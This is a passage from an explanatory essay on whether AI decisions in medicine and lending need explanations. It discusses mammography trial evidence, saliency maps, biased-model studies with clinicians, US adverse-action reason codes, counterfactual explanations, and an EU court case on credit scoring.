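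London wants more evidence than a developer's accuracy figures. He thinks hospitals should use a system only for tasks on which somebody has tested it, and should compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cites a model already in clinical use for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers independently tested it on pairs of patients, only one of whom had sepsis. It gave that patient the higher risk in 63 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Doctors may also gain little from access to an accurate model. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on diagnostic cases by itself, but doctors with access to it scored 76 per cent, hardly better than the 74 per cent of doctors without it.

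Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of paracetamol, which people trust because of the trials, regulators and doctors behind it, although researchers are still working out how it relieves pain. They add that understanding a system may not lead to trust. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that ranks patients fairly for donated organs, except that it penalises anyone who drives a red sports car. Nobody would trust this algorithm, even though everyone could understand it.

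The red car example also supports the other side of the argument, because people can object to the rule when they can see it. An opaque model that had learned the same rule could keep denying patients organs until someone thought to compare patients by the cars they drove.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening provides the best example of the evidence London asks for. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and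 two read those with a score of 10. The examination is the same for the woman either way, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next screening.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
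| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity: share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do. These results are strong evidence that the software helps a screening programme find more cancers with less work.

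The trial found 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI-supported mammography screening, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents the reduction as an established benefit. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20 per cent worse on this measure, and it did so by a narrow margin.

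About two thirds of the improvement in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the standard group, its sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4 per cent. Standard reading would presumably have found many of the extra cancers years later, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have made the woman ill, and treating those does harm. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither this kind of overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the rate of interval cancers is a very good substitute for mortality. However, the difference in that rate between the two groups might be due to chance.

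Other studies support the same conclusion, with smaller effects. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. It also describes a study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and the programme found about as many cancers as before.

### From the average to one woman

Suppose a woman's mammogram gets a score of 4. One radiologist reads it and sees nothing, and a year later she learns that she has breast cancer. The trial found that about 1.5 in every 1,000 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, but she can't learn from that figure whether a second radiologist would have spotted hers, or whether it was visible at all.

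A woman whom the clinic calls back is in a similar position. For every 1,000 women in the AI group, screening found about 6 cancers and raised about 15 false alarms, so a recalled woman had roughly a three in ten chance of having cancer. Results for narrower groups are more specific to her. For women with extremely dense breasts, for example, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives a sensitivity of 71.1 per cent with AI and 60 per cent without. But these are still averages, and it takes a biopsy to find out whether she has cancer.

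Drug trials have the same limitation, but software makers, unlike drug makers, keep changing the product. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of the program Transpara. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of earlier Norwegian screenings, version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5 per cent. The newer version looks better, but MASAI did not test it, and it would send different women to a second radiologist.

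Results can also depend on who operates the equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* cites an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent across operators. Five patients are too few for a reliable estimate, but the effect of a paracetamol tablet doesn't vary in this way with the person who gives it. MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography device in one country. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the trial did not record ethnicity.

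*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* compares AI to a radiography machine rather than a drug. Only specialists may operate such a machine, because somebody has to know how it can fail. *Stop comparing spells* gives an example in which this knowledge would matter. An alert puts a patient's chance of developing sepsis within six hours at 73 per cent, but the patient looks well and has normal vital signs. The model may have detected an early pattern that the staff missed, or it may be responding to some quirk of its training data. A trial could show that acting on such alerts helps on average, but the doctor would still have a reason to want to know which explanation is right for this patient.

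### The asthma rule

The standard example of finding an error by reading a model comes from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a model that learned readable rules from the same records included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

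Rich Caruana and colleagues explain where the rule came from in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The models learned from the deaths without accounting for the extra care, so they predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that kept their death rate low.

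The researchers decided not to use the neural network. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried that it had learned other dangerous patterns that no readable rule had brought to their attention. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, plus contributions from some pairs of factors:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

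Each contribution is a curve or a number that a doctor can inspect. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time a doctor could see its contribution and change it.

London replies that the prediction was correct, because asthmatic patients who receive the usual care do have a lower risk of dying. The mistake would be to use that prediction to decide who can do without the usual care, which cannot be determined from the records. He thinks a system should be tested on the exact decision it will inform.

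He is right about the source of the error, but testing might not have caught it. Testing the model on more hospital records would have supported the asthma rule, because the rule was true of those records. A trial that sent patients home would have measured the effect of using the model, but it would have led to the deaths of some asthmatic patients and might still have missed the problem. In an invented example, a trial has 10,000 patients in each group, including 500 with asthma. Under ordinary care, 950 patients without asthma and 25 with asthma die. With the model, better decisions reduce deaths among patients without asthma to 855, but deaths among those with asthma rise to 75. The trial could report 45 fewer deaths overall, although deaths among asthmatic patients had tripled. The researchers would discover this if they analysed asthmatic patients separately, which the readable rule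 would have prompted them to do.

### What heat maps show

The pneumonia records listed asthma by name, so a doctor could question that entry, but an X-ray is a grid of pixels with no named entries. The usual way to explain a network's output for a medical image is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the areas that most influenced that output.

A simple heat map uses the same kind of slope as training does, but here the slope measures how much the output f would change if the brightness xᵢ of pixel i changed slightly:

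heat of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

The program colours pixels with steep slopes red and the others blue. Other versions take the slopes from a later layer of the network, which gives larger, smoother patches.

A red patch over the left lung shows that the output is sensitive to that part of the picture, but not whether the network has detected fluid, a scar or a feature radiologists have no name for. The vertical bars in the formula above remove the sign, so the map looks the same whether brightening the area would raise or lower the predicted risk. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, quote Rudin's complaint that saliency maps do not "explain anything except where the network is looking".

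Whether a heat map reveals a network's error depends on the error. If the network has learned to recognise a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, the map may reveal this by highlighting the corner. But if it has learned that patients with damaged lungs survive pneumonia, because those patients went to intensive care, the map will highlight the lungs. A doctor would expect that and see nothing wrong.

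Hatherley and colleagues accept that heat maps only approximate what a network does, but think the maps can still be useful. They cite a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with the AI and a heat map than with the AI alone. With the heat map, they were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

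### Clinicians with biased advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a known fault. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. They assessed two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

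Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0 per cent accurate. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The difference heat maps made to the biased model's effect was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heat maps may therefore have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have offset the 11.3-point loss.

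In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps hinted at the bias by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age. To benefit from the maps, a clinician had to notice that the colour was on the bones, guess that the model was using them to estimate age, and conclude that its advice was worthless. A sentence saying that the model predicts pneumonia in people aged 80 or over would probably have been more useful, but somebody would have had to discover the bias first.

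Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison of biased advice with and without heat maps. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, confirmed that wrong advice does harm but did not test explanations. Among 259 clinicians, treatment decisions were 62 per cent accurate without AI and 50 per cent when the AI's prediction was wrong. Replacing the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of the lost accuracy in another group, but clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. The researchers chose which predictions to hide by looking up the correct diagnoses, which a hospital could not do.

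Other kinds of explanation may work better than heat maps, but the research conflicts. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, finds mixed results for heat maps and the most consistent benefits from explanations that use examples, such as similar past cases. Its strongest study, with 118 participants, measured outcomes such as trust and satisfaction, and two studies that reported better diagnostic accuracy had only 10 and 16 participants. But *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a radiography study in which explanations that pointed to features of the image helped more than typical examples. It also cites a study in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but not experts.

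These experiments apply London's standard to explanations themselves. A heat map, like the mammography software, is a tool that a hospital gives its doctors, and the evidence so far that it improves their decisions is weaker than the evidence for the software.

### Whether a good record is enough

Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), defends explanations on different grounds. People need to be able to pursue their own interests within the institutions that make decisions about them, which Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. This includes planning around the rules and, as Huang and Grote emphasise, contesting decisions. A good average record supports neither, because a person who learns that a system is right 95 per cent of the time still does not know whether it was right about her, or what she could say if it was wrong.

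Critics reply that this asks more of machines than of people, and Huang and Grote summarise several versions of the objection. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) warn of a double standard, since human decision-makers' thinking is also hidden. Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object that a right to explanation would require more openness than people expect of businesses, public policy or even good science, so its supporters should revise it heavily or give it up. Taylor also doubts that the available explanations identify what made the difference to a decision.

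Babic and colleagues think people are owed a justification rather than an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has an infectious disease and donates blood to find out, because that is easier than going to his doctor for a test. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because donating could put other patients at risk. In their view, post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to reveal a machine's motivating reasons but don't, whereas people can always ask an institution for normative reasons.

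They compare this to an appeal court, which checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to find out what was really going on in the judge's mind. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who insists on seeing inside the model. But an appeal court also has the record of the case, including the facts the judge relied on, and somebody who receives only a score or a place in a queue has no such record.

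### A patient and a borrower

The critics' position is strongest in breast screening, where the clinic and the patient both want to find any cancer and neither gains from a wrong result. A woman with very dense breasts can look after her interests if she knows that screening misses more cancers in breasts like hers, that only one radiologist read her mammogram, and that she can ask about a further scan. None of this requires an explanation of the network. Human radiologists could not tell her exactly how they recognise a tumour either, and few patients would refuse screening for that reason.

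A good record is harder to defend as sufficient when patients compete for treatment. Babic and colleagues imagine Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. They would justify his place by comparing his medical need, his chance of surviving the operation and the years he would gain with those of other patients, and would rule out race as a consideration. In an extreme version, 50 older white patients in poor health fill the first 50 places, and 50 younger, healthier Black patients fill the rest, with Tom at number 57. He could not discover this pattern from his own file, so he depends on somebody examining the whole queue. He also needs to see the facts the algorithm used about him, because examining the queue would not reveal that a clerk had entered the wrong test result for him. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedure requires explanations when AI allocates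 medical resources, however accurate the AI is.

Babic and colleagues extend the right to a justification to loans. In the invented example of Ruth, the lender refused her because its network scored her just below the cut-off. The lender could offer the excellent justification that it lends only to people who are likely to repay, does not use race, and has a model that predicts well. All of that could be true even if one of the missed payments on Ruth's file belongs to someone else.

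The lender's record is also weakest for refused applicants like her, because it never learns whether they would have repaid a loan. Its accuracy figures come mainly from people it accepted, whereas a recalled patient has a biopsy, which soon shows whether the alarm was false.

If a human loan officer might have refused Ruth on a hunch and told her even less, that is a reason to expect more of loan officers too. Ruth needs to see the missed payments on her file and to know whether the lender would have approved her without the one that isn't hers. The lender can check this by rerunning the network, without having to account for its weights.

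## Credit refusals in the United States: listed reasons and counterfactuals

In the United States, a refused borrower like Ruth would have a legal right to some of this information. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the law to race, age and other characteristics, and required lenders to tell refused applicants why. American lenders were therefore explaining refusals long before they used neural networks.

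### The duty to give reasons

The Senate committee that reported on the 1976 change expected that lenders would find it harder to discriminate if they had to state their reasons. It also expected that applicants would learn what was wrong with their credit and could improve it, and that they would have a chance to correct any false or incomplete information the lender had acted on. The same short letter therefore has to serve both what Huang and Grote call recourse and what they call contestation.

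The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers. A lender that refuses a completed application has 30 days to notify the applicant. The notice must give specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to ask for them, according to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication for banks. Even an enquiry can trigger the duty. For example, the CFPB counts it as a refusal when a lender tells a customer that it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy on her record.

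The lender must give specific reasons, and they must be the main ones. It may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the wording quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, a discussion among bank staff. But it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Appendix C to the regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Applicants therefore usually receive a few short phrases, known as reason codes. Appendix C also contains sample notices with a checklist of common reasons, and a lender that uses these forms properly meets its obligation.

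### Guidance on complex models and its withdrawal

This system developed around scoring methods that lenders could read. The CFPB (2022) confirmed in May of that year that lenders using complex algorithms must also give specific reasons. *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that this duty applied even if a model was too opaque for the lender to identify the reasons accurately. Lenders could not lawfully use such a model to refuse people. The CFPB also in effect asked for faithful explanations, warning in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation.

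The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to pick a reason from the sample form's checklist if it did not accurately and specifically identify why they had refused someone. BH Law PLLC's *CFPB Circular 2023-03* repeats one of its examples, in which a model rejects an applicant because of his profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. An applicant given that reason might look for a better-paid job in the same profession and be refused again.

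The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. Its list *Withdrawn Guidance*, still published in June 2026, includes both. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes Russell Vought, the acting director, who wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them. As of late 2026, the agency does not appear to have reissued either circular.

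The duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. A court could still decide that a vague checklist reason is not "specific", but an applicant's lawyer can no longer cite the circulars as the agency's current view. The CFPB has changed other parts of Regulation B, and two organisations sued over three of those changes on 29 October 2026. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, the three changes narrow a ban on discouraging people from applying, restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and remove a ban on policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification.

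Lenders must still state their reasons after these changes, but the last change affects what applicants can do with those reasons. Suppose a refused applicant learns that the age of her accounts counted against her, and can show that this factor shuts out one ethnic group without helping to predict repayment. Under the old rule, she could have used this to argue against the lender even if it had not meant to discriminate.

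### From points to reason codes

Lenders have traditionally scored credit with a scorecard, a points table much like the interpretable model that Ruth's lender could have built. Suppose a perfect file scores 705 points and the lender approves anyone with 600 or more. Nora applies and loses 60 points for her payment history, 45 for using a large share of her available credit and 20 for the age of her accounts. Her score is 705 − 125 = 580, so the lender refuses her.

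Ranking Nora's losses by size would give payment history, credit use and account age as the reason codes. The official commentary on Regulation B instead allows the lender to compare each of the applicant's losses with the average loss among people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or among all applicants. The table does this for Nora, with invented averages for people who scored about 600.

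| Factor | Nora's file | Points Nora lost | Average loss near the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | Two late payments | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Credit use | 60% of her credit limit | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Average age of accounts | 2 years | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| Total | | 125 | 105 | 20 |

Credit use is now the main reason, payment history comes next, and account age is no longer listed because Nora did better on it than the typical borderline applicant. Both lists describe the same scorecard correctly. For a model that only adds up points, SHAP would reproduce the last column if the lender compared Nora with the average borderline applicant. A neural network has no column of points to subtract, so its owner has to estimate the contributions and justify the estimate.

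Neither list contains any numbers, so Nora can't tell that she missed the cut-off by only 20 points, or which improvement would close the gap.

### A counterfactual for the same refusal

The scorecard also shows what Nora could have changed to be approved. It gives points in bands, and someone who uses 30 per cent of her limit or less loses only 20 points for credit use. If Nora cut her credit use from 60 to 30 per cent, she would gain 25 points and score 605. The counterfactual explanation is therefore that the lender would have approved her if she had been using 30 per cent of her available credit.

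Anyone can find this by reading the table, but a neural network has no such table. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), proposed a general method. The program looks for an altered file, x′, that gets the desired result while differing as little as possible from the real file, x:

choose x′ to minimise λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

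Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered file and y′ is the output that the applicant needs. The squared term is large when the altered file misses that target, and the program raises λ until the result is close enough. The distance d keeps the changes small. Wachter and colleagues suggested adding up the changes in each factor k after dividing by how much people usually differ on it:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

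MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a borrower and the median borrower. Dividing by it puts percentages and years on a common scale. If the MAD for credit use is 20 percentage points, Nora's reduction of 30 points is a distance of 1.5. She could also reach exactly 600 if her accounts averaged ten years old instead of two. If the MAD for account age is four years, that is a distance of 2, so the program selects the change in credit use.

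The formula uses only the model's outputs, so the method works without opening the model. The program submits an altered file, checks the result and tries another. It works the same way on a scorecard and a neural network, and the lender doesn't have to publish its weights, which appeals to companies that want to keep their models secret. The European Union's highest court has accepted counterfactual information as one possible way to explain a credit assessment. Anyone with access to the model can verify a counterfactual by running the altered file once to see whether it gets approval, though this does not show how the model arrived at either answer.

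Nora's case has an even nearer counterfactual. Each late payment lowers her score by 30 points, so she would have scored 610 with one late payment instead of two. If the MAD for late payments is 1, the distance is also 1. A lender offering advice would exclude this change from the search because she can't undo a late payment. That is reasonable if both late payments are hers, but if one belongs to somebody else, the lender has excluded the counterfactual that would have led her to the mistake.

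### What the advice leaves out

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), questioned whether changing a number in a file corresponds to anything a person can sensibly do. Nora owes $3,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit. She could halve her credit use from 60 to 30 per cent by repaying $1,500 or by taking out a second card with the same limit. But the new card would reduce the average age of her accounts from two years to one. If that lowers her score by another 10 points, she will have made the recommended change and still score only 595.

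The formula treated credit use and account age as if one could change without the other. Karimi and colleagues (2021), whom Huang and Grote discuss, recommend searching for the easiest action instead of the nearest file. The program would then need a causal model of how one factor affects others, such as how income affects savings. A lender couldn't build an accurate one from the outputs alone.

Distance in the data is also a poor measure of effort. A 30-point reduction in credit use counts as the same distance for everyone, whether or not they have savings. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, give the example of a parent who learns that $10,000 more income would have secured a loan but can't work extra shifts because of childcare. Paying for some purchases with a debit card might have been a better route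 to approval, but the parent would not learn this from that counterfactual. To tailor its advice, a lender would have to find out more about applicants' lives. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox, because an explanation meant to protect people's independence would involve more intrusion.

A factor may also matter outside the credit decision. Nora could pay down her card with the rent money, which would raise her score but put her home at risk. The advice also assumes that the lender will use the same model when she returns. If it has raised its cut-off to 610, her improved score of 605 will not be enough. Many methods assume that the decision is yes or no and that a larger improvement never hurts, but a lender may approve Nora at an interest rate that makes the loan a bad idea.

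Reason codes avoid some of these problems because they contain no instructions. Nora has to work out for herself what to change, which is harder but lets her use what she knows about her circumstances.

### Career counsellors and refused internships

Researchers have rarely tested this trade-off. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, computer scientists have proposed more than 350 ways of generating counterfactuals, but a survey of over 100 methods found that only 21 per cent had been tested with users. In three experiments, Upadhyay and colleagues compared counterfactuals and other explanations with reason codes.

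Participants recruited online played career counsellors to students who had failed to get an internship. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills. The counsellor saw a refusal letter with an explanation and chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. Each course added one star. The counsellor had to get the student accepted on reapplying as soon as possible, because these were first-generation students who could barely afford their rent. Counsellors earned a bonus of 10 cents for a successful plan that took one semester, 5 cents for two and 1 cent for three, although no task had a one-semester solution.

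Neither the hiring model nor the explanation included the timetable or the student's rent. In some tasks, the timetable allowed the student to follow the explanation's advice in two semesters. In others, following it took three, although different courses would have worked in two. Every participant saw both types of explanation used in that experiment. The table gives the results, counting semesters only for successful plans.

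| Explanation | Accepted | Semesters, suitable timetable | Semesters, unsuitable timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual (100 people) | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Reason codes (same people) | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| Feature attributions (100 people) | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| Reason codes (same people) | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals (102 people) | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| Reason codes (same people) | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

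Students got the internship about as often with one counterfactual as with reason codes, but they waited longer with the counterfactual when the timetable did not suit its advice. The averages imply that only about one in ten successful plans based on counterfactuals took two semesters, compared with about half of those based on reason codes. Most participants followed a counterfactual closely. With reason codes, they were more likely to mention time, and several skipped the most important skill because the course came too late.

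The feature attributions were bars showing each skill's relative importance. Adding them did not significantly improve the acceptance rate, and students waited slightly longer when the timetable was unsuitable. Some counsellors wrote that they had concentrated on the top skill because its bar was much longer.

Showing two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate by about 16 percentage points. When one of the two suited the timetable, it also reduced the average time from 2.34 semesters to 2.13. When neither did, almost everyone who succeeded took three semesters, and some participants wrote that they had felt they had no choice. In that case, a student facing eviction after two semesters would be better off with reason codes, while one who could wait would prefer the higher chance of success.

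In each experiment, about three quarters of participants preferred the alternative over reason codes, including in experiments where it had not improved their results. They liked the precise numbers in the counterfactuals, so a lender that judged explanations by customer satisfaction would probably choose counterfactuals.

The reason codes in these experiments were more useful than those on a real credit notice. Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the skills by their weight in the hiring model, so the top skill was the one where an extra star helped most. A lender's list reflects where the applicant lost points. If the lender ranks Nora's losses, payment history comes first, although she can do nothing about it except wait. The good results for reason codes may therefore not apply to credit.

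The participants were also not the people who had been refused, and the data came from a simple formula with four inputs. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the failures of counterfactuals still matter, because real life involves many more circumstances that an algorithm has no data on. That seems a fair warning, but the experiments can't establish how often a refused borrower would be in the same position as a student with an unsuitable timetable.

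### Errors that a counterfactual can miss

All the students in these experiments had received a correct refusal and needed to improve. Huang and Grote are mostly pessimistic about how well counterfactuals serve someone who thinks the decision was wrong.

Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debts are too high compared with her income. The bank has the wrong ratio, perhaps because a clerk mistyped a figure or the data are out of date. If the bank told Aisha that it would have approved her with a ratio below a certain level, she could calculate that hers was already below it. But the bank might truthfully tell her instead about some other change that would also have led to approval. Since a mistake can be anywhere in the file, no rule for choosing one counterfactual will reliably pick the one that exposes it. Huang and Grote recommend the simpler approach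 of showing applicants their records, letting them check the facts, and running the model again if something was wrong.

A model can also be wrong about someone whose file is correct. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not be if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a good argument that the model is wrong about him, if he knows how iron, anaemia and fatigue are related and can connect them with his own condition.

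Counterfactuals may be most useful in cases of discrimination. Kyle Behm had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skilled service jobs with employers that used personality tests. He needed to be told that he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly on the test. He would still have had to show that the score reflected his illness and that the illness was irrelevant to the work. An employer could instead have told him, perhaps truthfully, that more experience would have got him the interview. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2025), whom Huang and Grote cite, use the term "explanation hacking" for choosing among true explanations in one's own interest.

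Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual that reveals an improper reason, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision. Checking every possibility can take many tests, because improper factors can work in combination. A Black woman who was refused an interview might also have been refused as a white woman or as a Black man, but accepted as a white man. If each characteristic has two values, two characteristics require three tests and n require 2ⁿ − 1, so five require 31.

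A lender's model normally does not contain race, so there is no race entry in the file to change, and discrimination would have to work through other facts. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records used in lending can act as proxies. Nora could ask what would have happened with a different rent record, but the answer alone would not show whether that record was standing in for race.

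### Checking the credit file

American law already gives borrowers part of what Huang and Grote recommend for errors like Aisha's. According to compliance instructions on RegAlert, a lender that bases a refusal on a report from a credit agency must give the applicant the agency's name and contact details and tell her that she can get a free copy of her report. If the lender used a credit score, it must also give the score's date and source. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. Nora therefore has to combine the lender's reasons with the agency's facts herself.

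This combination can work well. With a reason code for late payments, she knows what to check in the report, and if one of the two late payments is not hers, she can dispute it with the agency. Her rights are less clear for newer kinds of data. PYMNTS points out that when a lender refuses a borrower after reviewing her rental history, her rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. If it came in a consumer report that contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it.

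Mistakes in credit reports are common enough for this to matter. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, had 1,001 people check their reports with a researcher's help and reported the results to Congress in December 2012. About a quarter found at least one error that might affect their credit score. After disputes, slightly more than one in ten people had their score change, and about one in twenty had it change by more than 25 points. An increase of that size would be enough for Nora, who needs 20 more points.

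The participants had not responded to a refusal, and they had help that a letter does not provide, so these figures show what careful checking can find rather than what people do with a refusal notice. Someone who receives three short phrases and an agency's telephone number may never order the report, or may not recognise which entry is wrong.

### Asking the model more than once

Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Nora could ask what her result would be without the late payment on her credit report that isn't hers. The model would return an approval, which would give her good grounds to ask the lender to review the refusal. She could then ask about her rent record or her occupation. The lender would find it harder to offer only harmless counterfactuals because it would no longer control which ones she saw.

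Questions are limited because the answers reveal information about the model. An applicant could work out much of a scorecard by changing one fact at a time, and outsiders with enough answers may be able to copy a more complicated model or infer private facts about other people. Applicants could also use the answers to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, and Huang and Grote expect already privileged people to be best at this. A lower limit reduces these dangers but makes applicants more likely to run out of questions before finding the error.

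People may not know what to ask, either. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows all her own habits but not which of them matters. A lender could publish the factors that most affect its model's decisions on average, which would narrow down the questions to ask. Huang and Grote also discuss Vredenburgh's suggestion of case workers, who would know the model and earlier disputes and could help people choose their questions. A case worker might have told Behm to ask about the personality test.

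All this costs money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much would be reasonable. But rerunning a file costs little, and an applicant who suspects an error in the data may need to ask only one question. Regulation B does not require the lender to answer it. Nora would have to dispute the late payment with the credit agency, wait for the correction and apply again.

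## Credit scores in Europe and the right to an explanation

In the European Union, the explanation that a company owes someone it has turned down can include the result of rerunning its model with different data. Nora can't make an American lender rerun its model without the late payment that isn't hers. The EU rule follows from a dispute over a 10-euro-a-month Austrian phone contract that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts in all member states.

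### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone company turned down a customer, whom the court papers call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it did not have to add to what it had already told her.

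According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had given CK only a score and a statement that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that she could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had sent CK nothing further.

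A hypothetical score shows why "equal weighting" explains little about a decision. An agency rates a customer's age, address and sex from 0 to 100 and averages the three ratings, and the phone company accepts anyone who scores at least 60. A customer rated 60 for age, 15 for address and 90 for sex scores 55 and gets no contract. The ratings have equal weight for every customer, including those with perfect scores, so to understand her refusal she needs to know that the agency rated her address 15.

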